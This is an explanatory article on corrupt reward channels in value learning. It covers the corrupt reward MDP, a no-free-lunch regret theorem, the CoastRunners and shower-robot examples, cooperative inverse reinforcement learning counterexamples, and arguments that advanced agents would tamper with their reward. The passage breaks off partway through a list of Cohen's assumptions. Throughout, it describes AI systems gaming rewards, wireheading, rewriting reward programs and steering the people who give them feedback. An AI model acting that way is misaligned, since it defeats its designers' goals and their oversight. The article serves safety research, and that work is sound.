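# Corrupt reward channels and uncertain feedback in value learning

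## True reward, observed reward and the channel between them

Value learning is the attempt to build a system that infers what it should aim for from evidence, instead of receiving a finished objective from its designers. The evidence is feedback, such as points, ratings, corrections, demonstrations, or records of what people chose to do. Any of it can be wrong, because sensors stick, raters misjudge, programs contain bugs, and a system that acts in the same world as its instruments can interfere with them. Research on corrupt reward channels examines how far a learner can still find out what people want when it can't treat any single piece of feedback as certain.

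The true reward is how good a state or outcome is by the standard the designers intend. The learner sees only the observed reward, a number or judgement that may differ from the true one. The feedback channel is everything between the two: sensors, programs, human judges and the link that carries their verdicts.

### The vocabulary of reward learning

Most of the theory uses the terms of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule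 for choosing actions, given what it has seen so far.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent learns from watching a person act rather than from numerical rewards. It infers which reward function would explain the person's actions, then pursues that reward itself.

Many of these learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the true reward before any feedback arrives. Its likelihood model gives the probability of each piece of feedback if a given hypothesis were true. The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to get the posterior, its updated probabilities for the hypotheses.

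### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, supplied the standard formal model. Their corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is a tuple

μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, T(s′ | s, a) the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and Ṙ the true reward function. Up to this point it is an ordinary MDP. The new element is the corruption function C, which takes a state and a true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there. With C_s for the corruption function in state s, the observed reward is

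R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The dot marks a true quantity and the hat marks an observed one. Where the channel works properly, C_s returns its input unchanged. The agent's policy can depend only on the history of states, actions and observed rewards, so an agent that treats observed rewards as true is in effect solving an MDP with R̂ in place of Ṙ.

The agent does not know the transition function T, the true reward function Ṙ or the corruption function C. Everitt and colleagues model this ignorance with a class of CRMDPs that has one member for each combination of these functions under consideration. The agent knows the class but not which member it faces. How much it can achieve depends on how wide the class is, and if the class contains every possible Ṙ and C, no policy can do well across all of it.

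"Doing well" needs a measure, and the measure is regret: how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy that knows the environment. Write Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀) for the true reward that policy π can expect to accumulate up to time t, starting from state s₀. Then

Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max over π′ of [Ġ_t(μ, π′, s₀) − Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀)]

The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret over all members of the class. Suppose a house robot can earn a true reward of 0.8 per step by cleaning the kitchen, while another spot gives a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1 per step. A robot that spends 100 steps on that spot observes a total reward of 100, but its regret is 80.

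### Four corrupted channels

Everitt and colleagues open with four cases, and each corresponds to a different shape of C.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets beside the course, not for progress along it, and the trainers assumed that the score would reflect racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In the CRMDP, the true reward is finishing position or finishing time, whichever the designers intended. The observed reward matches it over most of the course, but on the loop the corruption function C_s maps a true reward of about zero to a high observed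 reward.

The other three are hypothetical. In one, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading, so C_s maps every true reward to 1 in the shower state. In another, an intelligent agent takes control of its reward channel and sets its own reward, so the observed reward no longer tracks the true one across the whole set of states in which the agent controls the channel.

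The last case is a learner that watches a supervisor and systematically misreads what the supervisor does in a certain state. For example, a person might stop every evening at a locked gate to find the key, and the learner might conclude that the gate is a pleasant place to stand. The gate's "observed reward" is then the learner's own conclusion rather than a signal it receives, and C_s represents the gap between that conclusion and the truth.

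Everitt and colleagues point out that all four of their examples violate the natural assumption that observed reward always stays within some small margin ε of true reward. A corrupt state can have the highest observed reward and almost no true reward.

### Noise, misspecification, wireheading and tampering

Ordinary reinforcement learning can already handle noise. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, a 2025 paper on learning from unreliable rewards, defines a noisy reward as one whose mean equals the true reward, E[r(s, a)] = R(s, a), with some variance σ². Averaging n independent readings cuts the variance to σ²/n, so with enough readings the average approaches the true reward. The shower sensor, however, shows 1 on every visit, so the average over a thousand visits is still 1. Corruption in the CRMDP sense is this kind of systematic difference between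 observed and true reward, which more data from the same place doesn't reduce.

Some random errors are harmless even though they shift the average reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a program that passes or fails a language model's answers but, with probability p, inverts all the verdicts in a group of answers at once. If tests alone decide the scores, the expected learning signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so it keeps its direction as long as p is below one half. At p = 0.2, it has 60 percent of its original strength. The paper limits this result to this type of error. In contrast, a program that passes the same kind of wrong answer every time trains the model to produce that kind of answer.

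"Corruption" has a second meaning in learning theory. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), each reading is genuine with probability 1 − ε and arbitrary with probability ε, so for small ε most readings of any state are genuine. In a CRMDP, by contrast, the errors are tied to particular states, and a corrupt state can give a false reading on every visit.

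The boat's reward was misspecified, or badly written, because its score counter worked perfectly but counted the wrong thing. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which presents a simulation platform built at DeepMind, separates two assumptions that textbook reinforcement learning makes together. The first is that feedback is accurate, meaning that what the designers supply represents what they want. The second is that feedback is secure, meaning that it arrives as supplied, whatever the agent does. The boat race violates the first assumption, and an agent that seizes its reward channel violates the second.

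Tampering is corruption that the learner causes by acting on its feedback channel. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) does not count gaming a badly written reward as tampering, and sorts the remaining cases by which part of the process the agent interferes with. An agent can alter the program that computes its reward, or influence the feedback that trains this program. It can also leave the program alone and feed it false inputs, as a robot rewarded for collecting diamonds might do by taping a picture of a diamond over its camera lens. Anthropic compares reward tampering to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their salary, and trained language models have already done something similar.

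Wireheading is a form of tampering, but its meaning is less settled. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves and neglected to eat. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors apply it to interference with the reward program or its output. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply it to any manipulation of the measuring process. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking, a loose general term for collecting reward by unintended routes.

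The robot in the shower is hard to classify in these terms, because it broke the sensor by stepping under the water but may have gone there to clean the tiles. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback needs. They can, however, measure the difference between the value written on the supervisor's side and the value the agent later read.

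### What one corruption function hides

Everitt and colleagues deliberately treat misspecification, sensor failure, wireheading and misreading as one problem, which they state as learning to optimise the true reward despite possibly corrupt reward data, whatever the source. The framework is general because nothing in a CRMDP depends on why C_s has the shape it has. A method that copes with a given C therefore does so whether a bug or a short circuit caused the corruption.

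However, the CRMDP notation omits differences that matter to an engineer. Africa and Ting observe that a reward that measures the wrong thing calls for a better specification, while wireheading calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. The notation also omits the agent's own part in causing the corruption, because C is a fixed function of the state. A CRMDP represents an agent that rewrites its reward program as having moved to a state where the observed reward is high, just as the boat did when it entered the lagoon.

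Corruption can also depend on the type of feedback. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who relies on inaccurate news, which badly corrupts the supervisor's approval but does not affect a reward based on the supervisor's bank balance. A single corruption function can represent both types of feedback only if the state description also records which one is in use.

Misreading fits least well in this group. A broken sensor corrupts the observation itself, whereas in the case of the person at the gate, the observation was sound and the learner misread it because of its assumptions about people. Including misreading in C treats an error of interpretation as a corrupted signal, but the two need different repairs, since a more reliable channel doesn't help a learner that misunderstands what it observes.

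### Where a channel can fail

A sensor can give a false reading. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

Human judges can reward something other than what the designers wanted. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), paid labellers chose the best of several summaries, and a language model trained on their choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people in 96 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news articles. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not been judging quality in the way the model was meant to learn. They suggested that the labellers may have looked mainly for copying because it is easy to check, which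 let them work fast.

People have since handed much of the grading to reward models, which are programs trained on human comparisons to score answers automatically. These models add errors of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of answers, such as verbosity. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of the trained models and at −0.12 with those of people, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. Errors can also spread between domains. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others.

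Rewards can be corrupted in transmission even when people's judgments are correct. During the 2019 work on human preferences, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to C_s(ṙ) = 1 − ṙ in every state. The same bug also reversed the penalty that normally kept the model's text close to natural language, and with both reversed, the text remained fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, so with the reward flipped, the model learned to write only such passages. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

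A learner misinterprets human behavior when its model of people is wrong. For example, a chess player who loses a piece whenever the clock runs low did not want to lose it, but a learner that assumes competent play will infer that the player did.

### Fixed channels

A channel is fixed when the designers decide in advance what counts as feedback and how the learner should interpret it, and later learning can't revise either decision. The simplest case is a standard reinforcement learner, whose feedback is the number on its reward channel, which it takes as the true reward. An agent may still be able to tamper freely with a fixed channel, because fixing how feedback is interpreted doesn't secure the signal itself.

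Bayesian learners treat observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. But Kumar and colleagues point out that designers must specify the likelihood, P(observed feedback | true reward), before learning starts. The learner cannot estimate it from data because it never observes the true rewards it would need for comparison. Designers often assume that people act approximately optimally to get what they want. If this assumption is inaccurate, the learner may exploit any resulting gap between its posterior and the true reward.

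Suppose a learner has to find out whether people want short or long answers, and starts with even odds. Its designers have it assume that a rater picks the kind people want nine times in ten, independently each time. People actually want short answers, but this rater skims and always picks the longer one. After one comparison, the learner assigns "long" a probability of 0.9. After five, the odds in favor of "long" are 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. Each further comparison from this rater makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer, because its designers allowed for random errors but not for a consistent bias.

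## Why feedback alone cannot reveal the true reward

The learner with the skimming rater went wrong because its designers did not allow for a consistent bias. Suppose they had, and the learner weighed two explanations. Either people want long answers and the rater reports this faithfully, or people want short answers and the rater picks the longer one anyway. Under either explanation, the rater chooses the longer answer every time. The learner would then avoid becoming certain of something false, but it could not learn which length people prefer, because no number of these comparisons can favour one explanation over the other.

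### The argument premise by premise

The claim that any feedback could be wrong rests on three modest premises.

Feedback reaches a learner only through some channel. The learner sees a score, a rater's click or a person's visible behaviour, but not the chain of causes that produced it. Stuart Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* starts from the same observation, that an environment can give an agent only information about reward, not actual reward.

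Any record of feedback could have been produced by some possible channel from a different true reward. In a CRMDP, for example, C_s could return the number the learner saw in state s whatever the true reward there. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) gives an example with two buttons, exactly one of which earns a point each round. The player never sees the points, only a scorekeeper's reports. For four rounds the scorekeeper is known to be truthful, and reports that button M earns the point and button W does not. Then the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped and the scorekeeper is still honest, or the buttons are unchanged and the scorekeeper now reports the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same report on every later round, so the player can't find out which is true by playing more.

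Any check on a reward channel also comes through a channel, which could itself be corrupt. Nik Khah adds a "verified record" to the game, an independent statement of what one round paid. Comparing a single record with the scorekeeper's report for that round shows whether the scorekeeper is honest or lying, but only because the rules guarantee that the records are true and that a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops. Without the guarantee about the records, a true record that contradicts a lying report would look the same as a false record that contradicts an honest one. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about learners that receive information about each state from many sources. Without some further assumption, such a learner cannot distinguish a world in which no source is corrupt from one in which every source is corrupt in a consistent way.

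Certainty about the true reward therefore requires an assumption that the learner's data do not supply. The designers may have excellent grounds for that assumption, such as having built the sensor and tested it for a year. But their confidence depends on their own instruments and witnesses, and at some point they have to accept something without checking it further.

None of this implies that errors are common, and it is implausible that all feedback is corrupt. The point is only that any record could be false, because the record cannot prove otherwise. For a Bayesian learner, data change the odds between two explanations only through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one explanation makes the data than the other. When both explanations predict the same reports, the ratio is 1, so a player who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of an honest scorekeeper is still at 99 to 1 after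 a million reports. The player can act sensibly on those odds, but cannot become certain or discover from the reports that 99 to 1 was the wrong figure to start with.

Even a decisive check helps only a learner that uses it properly. Nik Khah gave verified records to three language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and asked for a one-letter verdict with no written reasoning. The models caught a lying scorekeeper at least 93 percent of the time. But the largest, with 72 billion parameters, called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38 percent of the cases where nothing in the game had changed. It made no mistakes on those cases when the prompt stated the answer. The Qwen models also failed to act on their correct verdicts. When a separate prompt asked which of two new buttons paid, they followed the report of a scorekeeper they had identified as a liar more than 80 percent of the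 time. Both families date from 2024, and Nik Khah acknowledges that a model allowed to reason before answering might clear honest scorekeepers more often.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem that quantifies how much an agent can lose by not knowing the true reward. They name it after the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready (1997), under which all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

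Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let the class M contain every true reward function and every corruption function. Write Reg(M, π, s₀, t) for the worst-case regret of policy π over this class. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π̌ of Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

The maximum on the right is over all policies, so it is the greatest worst-case regret that any policy could have. No learner, however sophisticated, can have a worst-case regret below half that value.

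The proof pairs each world with a reversed twin. Take any world μ with true reward function Ṙ and corruption function C. Its twin μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

Every good state in μ is a bad state in μ⁻, and the new corruption function hides the change, because it reverses the reward back before doing whatever the old one did:

C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

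The twin always belongs to the class. The possible rewards are evenly spaced, so 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is, and the class contains every corruption function, including C⁻. Both worlds produce the same observed rewards, so a policy behaves the same way in both.

Now count the true reward over t steps. A step that is worth r in μ is worth 1 − r in μ⁻, so if the policy expects to collect a total of G in μ, it expects t − G in the twin. Let H be the highest total that any policy can expect in μ, and L the lowest. The policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻, where it collects t − L. The regrets of our policy are therefore

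in μ: H − G

in μ⁻: (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L

The two regrets add up to H − L for every policy, so at least one of them is at least (H − L)/2. We then choose the world μ where H − L is largest. This largest gap is also the greatest regret any policy can have in any world in the class, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of that maximum.

The twins have the same transition function, so the theorem holds even for a learner that knows exactly how its actions change the world. This knowledge doesn't help when the only uncertainty is how observed rewards relate to true rewards.

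### The shower and the kitchen

Suppose a house robot can move freely between the shower and the kitchen, and its reward sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In world A, the robot's owners want it in the shower, so the sensor is accurate. In world B, they want it in the kitchen, so the sensor's readings are the reverse of the true rewards. Let p be the fraction of its time that the robot spends in the shower.

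| | Shower: true, observed | Kitchen: true, observed | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 − p |
| World B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | p |

The readings are the same in both worlds, so p is the same too. A robot that trusts its sensor has p = 1, so it loses nothing in world A and one point per step in world B. A robot that avoids the shower in case its sensor has short-circuited has p = 0, and its losses are reversed. The worst-case loss per step, which is the larger of p and 1 − p, is smallest at p = ½, where the robot loses half a point in either world. By this measure, the robot does best if it ignores its sensor and tosses a coin. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, since the reward for baking might be the corrupt one.

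With more rooms, the worst-case regret can be higher than one half. Suppose there are ten rooms and the sensor gives the same reading in all of them. However the robot divides its time, there is at least one room where it spends no more than a tenth of it. The class contains a world in which that room has a true reward of 1 and the other nine have 0, and in that world the robot's regret is at least 0.9 per step. The regret of a robot that divides its time evenly among the rooms never exceeds 0.9 per step. This fits the conclusion Everitt and colleagues draw from their theorem, that without assumptions no agent can outperform a random one.

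### Treating reward as evidence

A natural reply is that, instead of wanting high readings, the robot should want whatever its owners want and use the readings only as evidence of what that is. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had already proposed an agent like this. It uses its reward signal to learn a utility function, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are. The paper also constrained the agent's actions to remove the incentive to wirehead.

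In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare two idealised Bayesian agents. Both start with a prior that gives every world in a class a probability above zero. The reinforcement learning (RL) agent chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward, while the corrupt reward (CR) agent chooses the one with the highest expected true reward. If the CR agent concludes that a state's high observed reward is probably false, it avoids that state.

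If every corruption function were possible, all agents would fail and comparing them would be pointless. So Everitt and colleagues make two generous assumptions for both agents.

The **limited corruption** assumption says that the designers have made certain states safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that observed reward equals true reward there. At most q of the remaining states, called risky, are corrupt. The assumption can range from ruling out all corruption, when q = 0, to ruling out none, when there are no safe states and q equals the number of states.

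The environment is easy for the agent in three ways. The agent can travel from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so it never gets trapped. It can stay in any state for any length of time. High rewards are also common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so with δ = ½, at least half of them have a true reward of ½ or more.

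Everitt and colleagues admit that real environments seldom give an agent this much freedom of movement. They assume it because a failure in an easy environment is more informative than a failure in a hard one. The last condition also excludes needle-in-a-haystack problems, where no agent could be blamed for missing the only good state, because it is corrupt and looks worthless.

Under these assumptions one might expect at least the CR agent to do well. Theorem 16 of the paper dashes that hope. For any number of risky states |S_risky| and any q greater than 1 and no greater than |S_risky|, there is a class of worlds that satisfies both assumptions and in which, for both agents,

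lim (t → ∞) Reg(M, π, s₀, t) / t = 1 − 1/|S_risky|

With ten risky states, each agent's worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1.

Suppose ten states show readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. After exploring, the RL agent settles in the state that reads 1.0. In one of the permitted worlds, the top and bottom readings are swapped, so the state that reads 1.0 is worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is worth 1.0. Only two states are corrupt in this world, and the ten true rewards are still 0.1 through 1.0. The agent receives 0.1 per step forever, although another state would give it 1.0.

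Suppose instead that the CR agent's prior leads it to distrust perfect scores, and it decides that the state reading 0.9 has the highest expected true reward. In one possible world, that state is worth 0.1, the state reading 0.1 is worth 1.0, and the other eight readings are accurate. Again only two states are corrupt, and the agent sees the same ten readings as before, so it makes the same choice and loses 0.9 per step. If it decides that the lowest reading marks the best state, it loses 0.9 per step in the world where nothing is corrupt. Whichever reading the agent prefers, the worst state has that reading in one of the permitted worlds.

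For the CR agent, the theorem needs a condition on the prior. In at least one world of the class, after the agent has visited every state, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Otherwise the agent could remain indifferent between several states, and the proof would have no single preferred state to corrupt. Everitt and colleagues note that, for non-trivial classes, the priors that violate this condition have measure zero in the space of all priors, so a prior picked at random would almost surely satisfy it, though some very uniform priors do not.

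Theorem 16 concerns the worst world in the class, but the CR agent maximises its expected true reward rather than minimising its worst-case loss. If its prior matches how often the different worlds occur, no other policy does better on average. The world in which it loses 0.9 per step may be very rare. But the agent cannot learn from its readings whether it is in that world, so its performance depends on how well its designers chose the prior. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet", and they consider two alternatives. Letting a learner receive feedback about one state while in another can make the true reward learnable, and agents that choose at random among states that look good have a lower worst-case regret.

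### A learner that watches a person

The most developed version of this reply is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a robot act in the same environment and pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot must infer it from the person's actions. Everitt and colleagues regard CIRL as a way to build something like their CR agent.

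Russell argues that a robot of this kind has no reason to wirehead. When a person gives it a "reward signal", they are choosing a number, and this action is evidence about their preferences. The robot "can only be worse off" if it changes the source to mask the signal underneath. Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides of a conference talk, summarised the argument as "Hijacking the mechanism loses information". The robot also gains nothing by altering the person to be easier to please, provided the designers have set it to maximise what the person originally wanted.

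Everitt and colleagues report a dispute, mostly in conversations at conferences, over whether CIRL learners are immune to corrupt rewards. One side argued, as Russell does, that such a learner uses what it senses only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt it. The other side replied that the learner observes the person's actions, which depend on the reward function, but never the reward function itself, and that this leaves it as exposed as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

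The 2017 paper settles the question with a counterexample, Example 21 in its long version. The robot can always go to either of two states, s₁ and s₂, or wait. If it waits in s₂, what happens next depends on whether the person tries to leave for s₁ or tries to stay. An attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1 − p, and a person who tries to stay ends up in s₁ anyway with probability 0.5 − p. The robot doesn't know p and considers two hypotheses.

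| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| State the person prefers | s₁ | s₂ |
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| What the person does in s₂ | tries to leave | tries to stay |
| What the robot sees | an attempt to stay | an attempt to stay |
| Robot's view of the person in s₂ | corrupt | accurate |
| Chance of moving from s₂ to s₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose H1 is true, so the person dislikes s₂ and always tries to leave, succeeding half the time. Something about s₂ makes the robot misperceive every attempt to leave as an attempt to stay. The robot therefore sees a person who keeps trying to stay but leaves half the time, which is exactly what it would see under H2. Waiting longer only produces more of the same evidence, so if the robot initially believes its view is nine times as likely to be accurate as corrupt, it will continue to believe this. The robot therefore concludes that the person prefers s₂, and it stays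 there permanently and incurs the greatest possible regret.

The robot sees accurately in s₁, and a little evidence from there would expose the error. But the person's move in s₁ doesn't affect where they go next, so it gives no evidence about which state they prefer, and all the evidence about s₂ comes from s₂ itself. The same problem could arise even if the robot saw accurately in s₂. If drugs or propaganda had led the person to act against their own preferences there, the robot would record much the same behaviour, and behaviour alone does not in general distinguish a person's errors from their goals.

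Russell's argument and the counterexample are compatible because they concern different failures. Russell's robot knows that an action would mask the signal and so has no motive to take it, whereas the robot in s₂ has never masked anything, as far as it can tell, and stays there because it believes the person likes it there. In the 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues prove a version of the immunity claim with explicit conditions. A learner that directly pursues the true reward can have no reason to influence the data people give it, except to make the data more informative about that reward. The result requires that the data have no direct effect on the rest of the world or on the reward, and carry no information about how the world works. Even then, the learner's conclusions depend on its likelihood model. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual assumption that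 people are roughly rational does not describe data the learner has tampered with.

A learner can thus be badly misled by its feedback even if it has no incentive to corrupt it, though it is unclear how likely this is in practice. Everitt and colleagues concede that they needed a much more elaborate construction to trap a CIRL agent than an ordinary one, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable.

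### Trivial, or only scepticism?

The no-free-lunch theorem allows every corruption function, including ones that make observed reward unrelated to true reward. Nobody can learn from a signal that might be unrelated to the truth, and Everitt and colleagues agree that the result "is not surprising". They use it to press designers to state exactly how observed reward relates to true reward, since any guarantee depends on some such statement.

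Theorem 16 is not trivial, though, because it can hold even when all but two of the readings are accurate. With 1,000 risky states, two corrupt ones amount to 0.2 percent, yet the worst-case regret is 0.999 per step. Assuming that nearly all of the feedback is right therefore gives almost no protection to an agent that commits to a single favourite state.

Other assumptions do give protection, though it is limited. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives human comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped. Their bound on the learner's regret has two main terms. One grows with the square root of the number of training episodes, K, and is present even without corruption. The other is proportional to C, the total amount of corruption. If C stays fixed while K grows, the average regret per episode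 shrinks towards zero. But a rater who is wrong every time about one common type of question, as the skimming rater is, adds to C throughout training. C then grows in step with K, and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks towards zero.

The objection from scepticism about induction is harder to dismiss. The pairing trick works on any instrument. With "temperature" in place of "reward", the same proof shows that nobody can learn from thermometers alone whether it is hot, because in some possible world every temperature is reversed and no thermometer reveals it. Philosophers since Hume have known that past observations don't logically guarantee anything about the unobserved, but physicists continue their work anyway. If the theorem is just an instance of this problem, engineers can reasonably ignore it too.

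This objection seems right against the no-free-lunch theorem on its own. The proof uses nothing specific to reward, and an engineer who has tested a sensor thoroughly has as much reason to trust it as anyone has to trust a thermometer. But the learner is in a worse position than the physicist, whose doubts make no practical difference because they apply to all instruments at once. Someone who misreads a thermometer soon meets other evidence, such as ice on the puddles. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has just one instrument for each state. Everitt and colleagues call a corrupt state with an inflated reading "self-aggrandising" because nothing the agent observes elsewhere can contradict it.

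### How optimisation finds the errors

More importantly, a thermometer's errors do not usually attract the person reading it. A learner that maximises reward goes where the readings are high, and a reading can be high because the channel has failed there. Everitt and colleagues observe that in their opening examples, such as the boat in the lagoon and the robot in the shower, the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers. This would be very unlikely if corruption occurred at random.

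They also ran a small simulation in which an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the observed reward was accurate on the other 24. In the simplest version, one of those 24 was a goal tile with a reward of 0.9, and the rest were empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. It spent nearly all of its time on the corrupt tile, and after a million steps its average observed reward was 0.92 while its average true reward was below 0.01. Standing still on an empty tile would have earned it more than ten times as much true reward. Adding three more goal tiles made no real difference.

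Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, gives a formula for this drift. Let ŝ be the score that a learned judge gives to each case, and let X_hard be the set of cases it gets systematically wrong. Selection with strength λ gives each case a weight proportional to exp(λŝ), so λ = 0 leaves the cases as they naturally occur and larger values favour high scores more strongly. If q_λ(X_hard) is the share of misjudged cases after selection, then

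d/dλ log q_λ(X_hard) = Cov(H, ŝ) / q_λ(X_hard)

where H is 1 for a misjudged case and 0 for any other, and the covariance is taken over the selected cases. As long as misjudged cases tend to have higher scores than the rest, the covariance is positive and stronger selection always increases their share.

The growth can be fast. Suppose the judge misjudges 1 percent of cases, scoring each of them 1 and everything else 0. Misjudged cases then make up 60 percent of the selected cases at λ = 5 and 99.6 percent at λ = 10, even though the judge's accuracy on ordinary cases has not changed.

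The argument depends on the sign of the covariance. If a channel errs by giving good options low scores, the learner avoids them and loses their value, but it doesn't pursue options that only appear good. Gaikwad asserts without proof that the covariance is positive when the judge has inherited its bias from the feedback, but this need not hold for every bias. However, the learner can still be misled when errors don't inflate scores in general, if a few overrated options are within reach and it searches well enough to find them.

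Something similar happens when people train language models against automated judges. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compares reward models that score each step of a language model's reasoning. With two existing types, the reward rose quickly during training while the model's answers grew repetitive and its accuracy on the tasks fell. These reward models could not distinguish real reasoning steps from superficial repetition, so training pushed the model towards repetition. The paper's own reward model, which ties the score for each step to the final outcome, did not show this pattern, so the failure depends on the reward channel as well as on how strongly training optimizes against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites some evidence that, at least in some contexts, more capable AI systems are more likely to exploit their feedback in this way.

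A Bayesian learner with an accurate prior would discount extremely high reward readings according to how often such readings are false. But an error rate measured on ordinary cases doesn't establish how often that is, because optimisation changes which cases come up. A reward model that wrongly scores one ordinary answer in a hundred may wrongly score most of the answers that a model gives after training against it.

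## When a learner can influence its own feedback

The CoastRunners boat exploited an error that was already in its scoring rule. A learner that can influence its own feedback channel can also create new errors, so a channel that passed every test before training may still fail once the learner starts to influence it.

### How a channel becomes something to act on

Designers can define what counts as reward without controlling everything that causes it. An agent that looks for ways to increase its measured reward may find that it can act on the camera, cable, program or person that produces the measurement.

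In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. A cleaning robot has an instrumental goal to mop the kitchen floor because it can mop and a clean kitchen earns reward. If the robot can also raise its reward by editing the program that calculates it, it has an instrumental goal to do that too. An agent may be able to tamper with its reward using only its ordinary controls. In some versions of Super Mario, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, so an agent trained on the score could in principle play in a way that rewrites the score.

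*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent that learns its reward function from a person while also maximising that function has an incentive to influence the person's answers. The paper cites an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so the algorithm does best by telling the user the password.

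### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the most explicit argument that advanced agents would tamper with their feedback. It starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, the value of the world as a fraction of the best it could be. The box is always right, so the example excludes accidental measurement errors. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

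Michael Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that the agent's experience supports two explanations equally well. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number in the camera image. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computations than the camera image. The models predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a "1" written on it.

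Six assumptions lead from this ambiguity to a catastrophe.

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what produces points.
2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** If it considered one explanation a billion times likelier than the other and cared only about its next five rewards, testing them would be a waste. With two plausible explanations and a long future, a cheap test is worthwhile.
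3. **It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation.** This fails for a chess program, since "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. But an agent that already needs to understand computers and cameras for its work can represent the camera explanation at little extra cost.
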